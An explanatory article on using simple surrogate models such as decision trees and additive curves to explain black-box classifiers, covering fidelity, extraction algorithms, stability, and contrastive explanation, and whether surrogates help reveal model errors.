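# Simple surrogate models as global contrastive explanations of black-box classifiers, and whether they reveal errors

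## Black-box models, surrogates and what it means to reveal an error

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model, such as a short decision tree, trained to reproduce the outputs of a complex model whose workings nobody can follow. Because the surrogate describes the complex model's behaviour over all its inputs, it counts as a global explanation. It is also contrastive if it answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", such as why the complex model puts some patients in the high-risk class rather than the low-risk one. People build surrogates for several reasons, and one of the more ambitious is to help a reader find mistakes in the complex model that would otherwise go unseen. Whether surrogates succeed at this depends on what counts as a mistake and on what the reader could have found without one.

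### Classifiers and black boxes

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes the features of a case, such as age or blood pressure, and returns one label from a fixed set. Classifiers are usually built by supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives past cases with their recorded outcomes and searches for the model whose outputs best match those outcomes. Some of the evidence about surrogates comes from regression models, which work the same way but return a number instead of a label.

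Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes two kinds of black-box model. A model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as large neural networks are, or it may be proprietary. A proprietary model could be quite simple, but only its owner would know. A surrogate can be used for both kinds because building one requires only outputs from the original model.

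### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a hospital uses a black-box classifier to predict which patients will be readmitted within a month of discharge. An analyst trains a small tree on the classifier's outputs and tests both models on 100 new patients. The tree gives the same label as the classifier for 94 of them but matches the actual outcome for only 61. The tree is poor at predicting readmission, but it may be a very good surrogate because it was trained to copy the classifier.

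The 94% is the tree's fidelity and the 61% is its accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* defined both measures in the mid-1990s as percentages of the test cases. One of its trees, extracted from a neural network that predicted heart disease, agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients (fidelity) and with the recorded diagnosis on 81.8% (accuracy). The network's accuracy was 84.5%.

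In this invented example, the classifier and the tree disagree on only six patients, so the classifier's accuracy must be within six percentage points of the tree's, between 55% and 67%. The classifier also mislabels at least 33 of the 39 patients that the tree mislabels. A tree that labelled those 33 patients correctly would be more accurate but a worse explanation, because it would hide the errors the analyst is looking for. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) makes the general point that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce the original's errors and spurious relationships, so fidelity and accuracy need separate checks.

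In regression, a surrogate's fidelity to the model and its accuracy on the real data can differ even more. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear surrogate to it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the surrogate scored 0.92 against the network but 0.67 against the real costs. The network scored 0.87 on the costs, and a linear model trained directly on them scored 0.78, so the direct model was a better linear account of the costs than the surrogate. Eshbaugh's test on Californian house prices shows that fidelity can also stay almost the same where the network predicts badly. Fidelity was about 0.65 both for the middle range of incomes, where the network had trained, and for the top tenth, where it had not. Yet the network predicted prices much better than its surrogate in the middle range and worse than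 its surrogate in the top tenth.

A high fidelity can also be cheap. If the hospital's classifier flags only six patients in 100, a "tree" that never flags anyone agrees with it on 94. One remedy, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, records among others, is to compute fidelity separately for each class. Burger's remedy is to compare the surrogate with a trivial reference predictor:

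$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{surrogate's disagreement with the original}}{\text{reference's disagreement with the original}}$$

Burger defines disagreement as the average squared difference between predicted probabilities, which for labels alone is the share of cases where the labels differ. A tree with 94% fidelity disagrees with the classifier on six of 100 patients. If the classifier flags 30 of them, a reference that flags nobody disagrees with it on 30, so the tree's skill is 1 − 6/30, or 0.8. If the classifier flags only six, the tree's skill is zero at the same fidelity.

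A surrogate can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a surrogate could copy the outputs quite well with a rule about race, which the original never uses. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) similarly reports that when open language models stood in for closed ones, matching predictions did not imply that the same parts of the input drove them. A reader who finds race in a surrogate has therefore learned something about how the outputs differ across groups, but not yet about how the original computes them.

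### Two neighbours of the global surrogate

A local explanation covers a single case. The best-known method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the black box's outputs on artificial variations of one patient, so it is also a surrogate, but one meant to hold only near that patient. In a synthetic experiment, however, Burger found that local surrogates disagreed with the black box about twice as much close to the case being explained as over the whole neighbourhood (0.109 against 0.054 in squared probability). Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, attributed this kind of inaccuracy to where LIME draws its artificial cases. On a credit dataset, LIME's local fidelity averaged 0.67, and drawing the cases around the nearest point where the black box changes its label raised this to 0.85.

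For someone looking for systematic errors, the larger difficulty with local explanations is that each one explains only a single case. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out that reading many of them may take more labour than anyone can spare, and that it is unclear whether they can be combined without contradicting each other. A global explanation usually describes any single case less exactly, but it shows trends across cases.

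The other neighbour is a readable model that someone trains on the recorded outcomes and uses in place of the black box. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the two tasks as nearly identical optimisation problems. The readable replacement minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(w(x_i),\, y_i)$$

and the global surrogate minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(w(x_i),\, b(x_i)).$$

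Here $w$ is the readable model, $x_i$ the features of case $i$, and $S$ a penalty for disagreement. Fitting a surrogate instead of a replacement changes only the target, from the outcome $y_i$ to the black box's output $b(x_i)$. In use, however, a replacement makes the decisions itself, while a surrogate only explains decisions that the black box still makes. Rudin argues for replacement in high-stakes settings, partly because an organisation with a surrogate must "troubleshoot two models rather than one".

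### From rule extraction to distillation

The idea grew out of work in the late 1980s and 1990s on turning trained neural networks into if-then rules. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives a small example. A network has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and it outputs "yes" when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely: inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on; or 1 and 2 are on and 5 is off; or 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off.

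This approach was impractical for larger networks, because *n* yes-or-no features allow 3ⁿ possible rules of this kind, or about 200 trillion for 30 features. Saito and Nakano's 1988 method, among the earliest, limited the length of the rules to keep the search manageable, but as a result it could accept rules that were not true of the network. Other methods required a special architecture or training procedure.

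Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, dropped the search through rules. It treated the network as an oracle, a source of labels for any cases it chose to submit, and grew a decision tree from those labels. Because it used only the network's outputs, it could work on any opaque classifier. On four datasets, its trees had at most 15 branching points and reached fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9%. Craven's thesis put validation first among the reasons for wanting such trees. Users of a medical diagnosis system, for example, need to know how it reaches its decisions before they can trust it. This aim differs slightly from looking for faults, and TREPAN's published scores measured fidelity, accuracy and size, not the number of faults found.

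A second line of work also trained one model to imitate another, but readability was not a goal. In *Model compression* (2006), Bucilua, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil reduced the resources needed to run ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers by training a smaller, faster model to imitate the ensemble, usually with little loss in performance. The small model could be as opaque as the ensemble. Tan and colleagues later used this technique, by then known as distillation, for explanation. Their imitator was an additive model, which sums one curve per input feature, so a person can plot and read each curve.

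### Two kinds of fault

Suppose the hospital's classifier labels a patient as unlikely to return, and the patient is back in nine days. This is a prediction error, an output that disagrees with the recorded outcome. An analyst can find prediction errors without understanding how the model works, by holding back some records during training, running the model on them and counting the mismatches. Test accuracy, which is calculated from this count, doesn't show where the mismatches fall. If the classifier is wrong on 37 of the 100 patients, the 37 may be scattered, or 25 of them may be people over 80 who live alone. The second case would be a systematic error, a fault concentrated in a subgroup that one can describe. The analyst can find this too from the held-back records, by sorting them by age and household.

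A confounded pattern is a different sort of fault, because it fits the records but misleads anyone who acts on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a constructed example from cancer care. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those with the best expected survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour has been growing, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours the worse prognosis, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The patients who would have benefited from treatment now die sooner without it, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before.

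No test on held-back records would have revealed the problem. Those records come from the same patients under the same treatment habits as the training data, so the pattern holds in them too, and a model that has learned it scores higher than one that has not. Testing on records from another hospital may not help either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that good performance on historical data, including in external validation, does not guarantee that decisions based on the model will benefit patients.

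Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. According to *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a pneumonia model that predicts lower risk for patients with asthma is good for a health insurer but needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, while a doctor deciding whether to give that care needs to know how they would fare without it.

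A surrogate alone cannot establish either kind of fault. It is trained on the classifier's outputs rather than on recorded outcomes, so the tree shows what the classifier does but not whether any label is wrong. To find wrong labels, the reader has to compare them with the recorded outcomes. Even those outcomes do not expose a confounded pattern, which the reader can recognise only with knowledge from outside the data, such as a doctor's judgement that a rule makes no clinical sense. A surrogate might help by putting the rule in a form the doctor can read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* describes a project in the 1990s that decided against using its most accurate model, a neural network, on patients because it was not readable in this way. A readable model trained on the same records had revealed one dangerous pattern, and nobody could tell what others the neural network contained.

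### Better than what?

The claim that a surrogate reveals errors better than the original model does can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading may provide no support for the others.

On the most practical reading, the comparison is between an analyst who has a surrogate and one who has only the original model's outputs and test results. An example of a surrogate displaying a fault doesn't show that the surrogate helped, since a table of errors by age group might have displayed the same fault in less time. A study would have to give analysts the same model, with the same faults, and the same amount of time, with and without the surrogate, and count the faults found in each condition. Surrogates probably have their best chance of helping with confounded patterns, which no table of errors contains. Even then, an analyst without a surrogate could tabulate the classifier's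 average output for each diagnosis and notice something odd.

When the original model is itself readable, as a large decision tree is, or a secret formula once its owner discloses it, a surrogate has to be compared with the original. Rudin's argument against surrogates is strongest here. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Craven's five-input network shows that a perfect copy is possible, and he notes that any network with discrete inputs and classes can be described exactly by finitely many rules. For a network of realistic size, though, there may be far too many rules to read, and a surrogate short enough to read will normally leave something out. A surrogate's one possible advantage over a readable original is brevity. To test whether brevity is worth the loss, an experimenter would have to give some people the original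 and others the surrogate, and compare how many errors each group finds.

The remaining reading is a comparison between surrogates and other explanations of the same black box, such as feature-importance scores. Tan and colleagues compared additive surrogates with three other methods on five datasets, adapting those methods where necessary to give global explanations. On pneumonia records, the surrogates matched the neural network more closely, with a typical error of 0.35 against 0.43 to 0.47 for the other methods, while all the methods predicted deaths about equally well. This shows which explanation copied the network most closely, but not whether a doctor would have caught more of the network's mistakes by reading the surrogate's curves than by reading a list of importance scores. Answering that would require testing each kind of explanation on a model with known faults.

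## How a surrogate is fitted to a black box

Fitting a surrogate can take only a few lines of code. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, gives an example that fits a decision tree to the labels a neural network assigns to the training cases. A limit of three levels of splits keeps the tree readable.

This method soon runs short of cases because a tree divides its training cases at every split. After four rounds, 400 patients become groups of about 25, and a fifth split chosen from 25 patients depends heavily on chance. An analyst who can run the black box can make up new patients and use it to label them. Craven and Shavlik used this approach in the 1990s.

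### Growing a tree on invented cases

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes an algorithm that begins by estimating what realistic inputs look like. It fits a mixture of Gaussians, which is a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the training cases. Cluster $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$ and, for each feature $i$, a mean $\mu_{ji}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. Within a cluster the features vary independently, which makes the next step easy.

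The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every case the black box's most common label. Leaves further down are boxes in the space of features, such as "aged 50 to 70 with two to five earlier admissions". To split a leaf, the algorithm draws $n$ new cases from the part of the mixture that lies inside its box. It first works out how much of each cluster falls there:

$$\tilde\phi_j = \phi_j \prod_i \Pr[\,s_i \le z_{ji} \le t_i\,]$$

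Here $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the lower and upper limits of the box on feature $i$, and $z_{ji}$ is a random draw from cluster $j$'s bell curve for that feature. The algorithm picks a cluster with probability proportional to $\tilde\phi_j$, then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits, so every draw lands in the leaf. The 1996 born-again method draws from the whole distribution and discards those outside the leaf. If a leaf holds one case in 1,000, that method needs about a million draws to collect 1,000 cases.

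The black box $f$ then labels the new cases, and the algorithm compares all splits of the form "feature $i$ is at most $t$". It scores them by Gini impurity, the chance that two cases drawn at random from a leaf carry different labels, multiplied by the share of all cases that the leaf holds. If $C$ stands for the conditions that define the leaf,

$$H(f,C) = \Big(1-\sum_y \Pr[f(x)=y \mid C]^2\Big)\cdot \Pr[C].$$

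The gain of a split is the drop in impurity that it brings:

$$G(i,t) = H(f,C) - H(f,\,C \wedge x_i \le t) - H(f,\,C \wedge x_i > t).$$

The algorithm finds the best split for every current leaf, makes the one with the highest gain, and labels each new leaf with the class the black box predicts most often there. It repeats this until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split has any gain.

### One split by hand

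In the hospital example, again with invented numbers, the algorithm draws 1,000 patients, and the readmission classifier flags 400 of them as high-risk. A single leaf containing all 1,000 patients has a Gini impurity of $1 - 0.4^2 - 0.6^2 = 0.48$.

One candidate split is at age 70. Of the 600 younger patients the classifier flags 120 (20%), and of the 400 older ones it flags 280 (70%). The impurity after the split is

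$$0.6\,(1-0.2^2-0.8^2) + 0.4\,(1-0.7^2-0.3^2) = 0.192 + 0.168 = 0.36,$$

so the gain is 0.12. A second candidate separates patients with more than one earlier admission from the rest. It gives two groups of 500, with 275 and 125 flagged patients, and an impurity of 0.435. Its gain is only 0.045, so the algorithm splits on age.

The algorithm then draws 1,000 new patients in each of the two leaves. Suppose the best split among the older patients lowers the impurity within their leaf by 0.12, and the best split among the younger ones lowers theirs by 0.10. The algorithm multiplies each reduction by the leaf's share of all patients, which is 40% for the older patients and 60% for the younger. The gains are then 0.048 and 0.060, so it splits the younger patients' leaf first, even though that split lowers impurity less within its own leaf.

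This weighting works against small groups. A split that separates 2% of patients from everyone else can gain at most about 0.04, even if the classifier flags everyone in the group and no one outside it. Splits that capture odd treatment of a small subgroup therefore tend to appear late in the tree or not at all, and overall fidelity may be high without them.

### What the convergence theorem promises

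Let $T^*$ be the exact greedy tree, the one this procedure would grow with unlimited samples, and $\hat T$ the tree it grows with $n$ samples per split. Bastani and colleagues prove that for any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, however small, there is an $n$ for which

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[\hat T(x) = T^*(x)\big] \ge 1-\epsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $P$ is the estimated distribution of inputs. The proof assumes that $P$ has a continuous, bounded density over a finite range, which cutting off the tails of the Gaussians takes care of, and that no two splits tie exactly for best.

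The theorem is about sampling noise, not how close $T^*$ is to the black box. In the invented example, the tree with one split agrees with the classifier on 480 younger and 280 older patients, or 76% of the total, and agreement would stay at about 76% even with unlimited samples. The theorem also doesn't specify how large $n$ has to be, and it measures agreement over cases drawn from $P$, which may differ from the patients the hospital sees.

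Growing a tree one best split at a time can miss a tree that fits the classifier well. For example, a classifier might flag patients who are over 70 or live alone, but not both. If half the patients are over 70, half live alone, and the two facts are unrelated, splitting on either one leaves half the patients on each side flagged. The gain is therefore zero and the algorithm stops at a single leaf, even though a tree with four leaves would copy the classifier perfectly.

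Some programs search for the best tree within a size limit instead of building one greedily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that these programs could fit surrogates if the analyst replaces the recorded labels with the black box's outputs. It also reports a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any random forest or similar ensemble, which combines the outputs of many trees, can be converted into an exactly equivalent single tree of minimal size. That tree has perfect fidelity, but it is not guaranteed to be small enough to read.

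### Fidelity and stability of extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, the standard greedy algorithm, on all 12 problems they tested. For classifiers with two classes, they measured fidelity by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the tree flags most of the cases that the black box flags and few others. On prostate cancer data with 97 patients, their trees copied a random forest with an F1 of 0.900, against 0.818 for CART. On breast cancer data with 569 patients, the margin was smaller, 0.957 against 0.945. Invented cases probably help most where real ones are scarce, though on a skin-disease dataset of 366 patients the gain for a random forest was only 0.003. Some copies remained rough. The tree extracted from a program that drives a simulated car up a hill chose the same action as the program 81.3% of the time, against 78.6%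 for CART's tree.

A surrogate tree with high fidelity may still differ from the tree a second run would produce. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one classifier of diabetes risk and counted how often corresponding nodes in two trees had the same feature and threshold. With 2,000 samples the share was 0.52 for their method and 0.22 for the born-again method. With 20,000 samples it was 0.67 and 0.25. Even with the larger sample, about a third of the nodes in their trees changed from one run to the next, although the black box stayed the same. A suspicious split in a single tree may therefore be an accident of sampling, which an analyst can easily check by growing the tree again.

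Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many invented cases a reproducible split needs. From a first sample of $n$ cases, their test estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would put the runner-up ahead of the current best split. If $p$ is above the level $\alpha$ that the analyst tolerates, the sample has to grow to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

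where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. Suppose that 1,000 cases give $p = 0.25$ and the analyst tolerates 0.1. The new size is $1{,}000 \times (1.282/0.674)^2$, or about 3,600. Halving the gap between the two splits quadruples the number required.

Getting the same tree each time can take a very large number of invented cases. In a simulation with five features, Zhou and colleagues extracted five-layer trees from one random forest 100 times, and all 100 had the same structure only when each split could draw on up to a million cases. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million cases did not improve this much. Trees can therefore copy a model about equally well and still be different explanations of it. Zhou and colleagues also used answers from 836 people to an 88-question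 depression screening. With up to 500,000 invented cases per split, the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 runs. It needed answers to at most five questions and agreed with the forest for 90% of people.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the forest's predictions within each leaf still varied more than chance would explain. In both of their real datasets, the trees reached their depth limit before the test results justified stopping, so the readable trees left out some of the forests' structure.

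### Distillation into curves

An additive surrogate replaces the tree with a sum of curves, one for each feature:

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, fit the curves by minimising the average squared difference from the black box's output $F$ over the training cases:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(x^t) - \hat F(x^t)\big)^2$$

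For a classifier that predicts probability $p$, $F$ is the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than $p$ itself or the label. If the age curve is 0.7 higher at 80 than at 60, the black box's odds of readmission roughly double between those ages, according to the surrogate, since $e^{0.7}$ is about 2. The curves can be smooth splines or sums of many small trees that each use one feature. The choice made little difference to fidelity on the five datasets Tan and colleagues tried.

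Many black boxes also contain interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. A sum of single-feature curves has no terms for interactions. Tan and colleagues explain that the curves absorb whatever part of an interaction such a sum can reproduce, and the explanation omits the rest. Two terms from their test function are affected differently when all features vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The term $x_1x_2$ averages to zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$, so it adds nothing to either curve. The term $|x_3|^{2|x_4|}$ averages to $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ at a given $x_4$, which adds a sharp peak at zero to the curve for $x_4$.

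The vanishing term is the main concern for anyone looking for errors. Suppose a drug raises a black box's predicted risk for men and lowers it by the same amount for women. If half the patients are men and prescriptions don't depend on sex, the drug's curve is flat, and a reader would conclude that the black box ignores the drug.

### When a tree copies better and when curves do

Tan and colleagues also fitted decision trees to the neural networks for these five datasets. One of the datasets, Bikeshare, records hourly bicycle rentals. The table gives errors against the recorded outcomes, so it shows accuracy, not fidelity. AUC is the percentage of pairs with one case from each class that a model ranks in the right order.

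| Model | Bikeshare (error) | Loans (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO credit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.1 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Curves | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Curves plus pairs of features | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 79.4 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

The tree's advantage on Bikeshare comes from interactions between features. Demand at five in the afternoon depends on whether it is a working day, and separate curves for the hour and the type of day cannot express that. Adding surfaces for pairs of features makes the additive surrogate perform as well as the tree, but it also gives people more to read because 12 features make 66 possible pairs. On the pneumonia and credit data, the curves do no worse than the network, while the tree does worse than both.

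Tan and colleagues measured the curves' fidelity on Bikeshare and found a typical difference from the network of 0.92. We can roughly estimate the trees' fidelity if we assume that a surrogate's departures from the network are unrelated to the network's own errors. The surrogate's squared error is then the network's squared error, 0.38², plus the square of the surrogate's distance from the network. Solving for that distance gives 0.90 for the curves, close to the measured value, and about 0.46 for the tree, a much closer copy.

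But that tree is far too big to read. Tan and colleagues found that a tree needed six levels and 64 leaves to match the curves, and they could hardly read it even on a full page. The largest tree that fitted legibly on a sheet of paper had four levels. Its error in predicting the recorded rentals was 1.16, compared with 1.07 for curves limited to the same five features. On this dataset, then, trees copy better than curves only when they are too big for people to use.

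### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the general problem as a single objective, which in simplified form is

$$\min_g \;\; \text{disagreement}(g, b) + \lambda \cdot \text{complexity}(g),$$

where $g$ is the surrogate, $b$ the black box, and complexity might be the number of leaves or rules. The weight $\lambda$ says how much fidelity the analyst will give up for one leaf fewer. No choice of $\lambda$ removes the conflict. Zhou and Hu (2023), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning*, expect that for a large model with complex behaviour, a surrogate will either copy poorly or be too big to interpret. Their preferred remedy is evolutionary search, which works on a whole population of candidate surrogates and can pursue both aims at once.

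The conflict eases if the surrogate has to hold only for inputs in a limited region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of that region coverage. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted linear surrogates to its outputs inside circles of different sizes around one case. Shrinking the circle raised fidelity but also changed the explanation. The first feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Someone reading the widest surrogate would think that increasing the feature makes the network more likely to predict a class, when near that case it makes the network less likely to do so.

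A global surrogate runs the same risk, because it depends on which regions the query points come from. Bastani and colleagues sample theirs from the Gaussian mixture. Since features vary independently within a cluster, some of the sampled patients may be nearly impossible, yet the black box's predictions for them affect the tree as much as its predictions for anyone else. Zhou and colleagues stay closer to the data by adding random noise to real cases. Tan and colleagues can use the training cases alone, which suits a secret model whose owner has released scores for a fixed set of people but will not run it on new ones. However, the surrogate then has little data where cases are sparse. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, which seems the minimum an analyst should do before treating an odd rule as a fault of the black box.

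### Trees with equations in their leaves

Model-based trees are a compromise between trees and additive models. Each leaf holds a small linear equation instead of a fixed label, so the splits can model interactions. In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) tested four algorithms for fitting these trees on simulated data.

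In one test, the effect of a feature changed abruptly between four subgroups. Two of the algorithms, SLIM and GUIDE, split on the features that defined the subgroups. When they copied a boosted ensemble of trees at the setting Herbinger and colleagues examined most closely, they produced exactly four leaves in every run. The other two, MOB and CTree, split on the feature whose effect varied. They needed many more leaves and still copied the black box less well. A reader looking for a mistreated subgroup would want a tree from SLIM or GUIDE, because its splits use the features that define the subgroup.

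When an interaction was smooth, no algorithm found a short description of it. SLIM's trees for a similar ensemble reached a fidelity of 0.963 with about two leaves, 0.981 with seven and 0.991 with 14, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each extra leaf adds an equation to read and compare. MOB and CTree gave more stable trees in this case, but Herbinger and colleagues suggest also considering additive models with pairs of features when most interactions are smooth.

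### Surrogates for language-model classifiers

Text has no short list of features such as age and blood pressure, so a surrogate for a text classifier has to build its rules from something else. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 propose alternatives. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) uses whole example sentences, and its surrogate explains a label by how similar the text is to them.

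*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents GloVE, a method that uses concepts to explain language models that judge whether a request is harmful. For each request, a second language model proposes concepts for and against the verdict, such as "violent language". GloVE keeps the concepts that match the words that most influenced the verdict, then merges similar ones into a short set of rules. Language models propose, check and merge the concepts, so the readable rules themselves depend on black boxes.

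On seven datasets, GloVE's rules agreed with one judge, Granite Guardian, on 71% to 98% of requests, while a decision tree built on single words agreed on 22% to 71%. With a second judge, LlamaGuard, the ranges were 57% to 97% for GloVE and 61% to 99% for the tree, and neither method was clearly ahead. Some of the high figures come from collections of harmful requests, where a rule that flagged everything would presumably score well too. The opposite problem appears on XSTest, a dataset for finding exaggerated caution, where the tree agreed with LlamaGuard on 63% of requests but had an F1 score of 0.08, which means the two almost never flagged the same request.

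*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs access to the classifier's internal activity, so its method does not work on a true black box. It translates that activity into words from the model's vocabulary, then fits a rule whose variables are the on-off states of a few of these words. On six tasks, including spam and toxicity detection, a rule with one variable matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 matched 88.8%. The variables' names need careful interpretation, because in about nine activations out of ten the word itself does not appear in the text. In one toxic message, for example, the variable "hate" was active at the words "dark" and "shameless".

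Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text, so the rule can run without the original classifier. With these predicted variables, the rule's fidelity to the classifier's decisions rose to 91.1%, although all 16 matched what was active inside the classifier for only 18.4% of texts.

On the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong, the 16-variable rules gave the same wrong label 66.2% of the time, well below their overall fidelity. Rules built on literal words did so 50.9% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept the 16 variables but refitted the weights to the true labels, the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the errors. A similar rule would therefore have made most of the mistakes that the surrogates copied, even without being fitted to the classifiers' decisions.

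## What a global explanation can contrast

To use a readable tree or set of curves to answer "why this rather than that?", someone must first choose the "that", which determines which part of the surrogate matters. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why it struck India rather than another country with the same drought. The Indian government's failure to store food may explain the second contrast. Both factors caused the famine, but each explains only one of the two contrasts.

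### Facts, foils and the difference between them

A contrastive question is about why one thing, the fact, happened rather than another, the foil. According to Lipton, explaining the contrast usually means finding a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the foil's case. In his example, Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it.

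Two rival accounts handle this example badly. The first requires explaining the fact and then showing that it ruled out the foil, but Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting paresis too. The philosopher David Lewis proposed instead citing a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil. Smith's syphilis could not have given Jones paresis, so it counts as an explanation on Lewis's account even if Jones also had syphilis.

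Lipton also explains why contrast helps with diagnosis. If a car is emitting black smoke, a complete explanation of the smoke includes many causes that the engine also needs to run, and removing one of those could stop the car. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally excludes the causes that both conditions share. An analyst looking for faults in a classifier would benefit from the same kind of question, but it requires a foil that represents the classifier working normally.

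Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that explanation software should build on this literature. In his main example, a program labels an image as a spider and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program can answer that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. The number of legs would not explain why another image is a beetle rather than a fly, since both have six. Miller adds that giving two complete explanations, one per label, wastes the advantage of a contrastive question, because the user would still have to find the difference.

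Miller's survey concentrates on explanations of single events. A global contrastive explanation extends the idea to a pattern in the model's behaviour, such as high risk scores for a whole group of patients. This pattern is the fact, and the foil can be another class, the recorded outcomes or a second model.

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) distinguishes counterfactual contrasts, in which the foil did not happen, from bi-factual ones, in which both the fact and the foil happened. Asking why a classifier chose "high risk" rather than "low risk" is counterfactual, because the classifier never gave the second label. The question gives no evidence of which label was right. Asking why the classifier scores a group as low-risk when many of its members returned to hospital is bi-factual, and the returns are evidence of an error. A contrast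 with a second model's outputs is also bi-factual, but those outputs may be wrong.

### One class against another

Suppose the surrogate tree for the hospital's readmission classifier has four paths:

- over 70, with more than one earlier admission: high risk
- over 70, with at most one earlier admission: low risk
- 70 or younger, taking more than five medicines: high risk
- 70 or younger, taking at most five medicines: low risk

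To explain why the tree labels the first group high risk rather than low risk, a reader compares that group's path with a low-risk path and drops the conditions they share. The second path shares the age condition, so the explanation is the number of earlier admissions. The fourth path shares no conditions, so the explanation must include age, admissions and medicines. Both explanations are correct because the tree labels two different groups low risk. Choosing the path that shares the most conditions gives the shorter explanation.

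The Python library explainy offers four explanation methods. Its documentation, *black-box model explanations for humans*, classifies surrogate models in general as global and contrastive, and permutation importance, which measures how much each feature matters to the predictions, as global and non-contrastive. It defines contrastive explanations as those that trace a decision path and describe differences from other outcomes, while non-contrastive explanations report the weights of features.

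By this definition, only some surrogates are contrastive. The code of explainy lets the user choose a tree or a linear model as the surrogate and describes both as contrastive, but a linear model has only weights, not a decision path. With two classes, the weights are arguably contrastive already, since each measures a push towards one class and away from the other. With more classes, the user has to compare the weights for different classes. Suppose a linear surrogate scores three destinations for patients leaving hospital, and each extra decade of age adds 0.5 to the score for a rehabilitation unit, 0.5 to the score for a nursing home and nothing to the score for the patient's own home. Age has a large weight for both institutions, but because the two weights are equal, age can't explain why the black box predicts a nursing home rather than a rehabilitation unit. It can explain why the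 black box predicts a nursing home rather than the patient's own home.

Sokol and Flach (2020) criticise LIME, the local method described earlier, on similar grounds in *LIMEtree*. LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, so users have to relate the explanations themselves, and the same part of an image may be important for two classes to different degrees. LIMEtree replaces the linear models with a single tree that estimates the probabilities of several classes at once, and generates contrasts by comparing paths. Sokol and Flach fit the tree around one image, so its contrasts are local, but path comparison works the same way on a tree fitted to the whole dataset.

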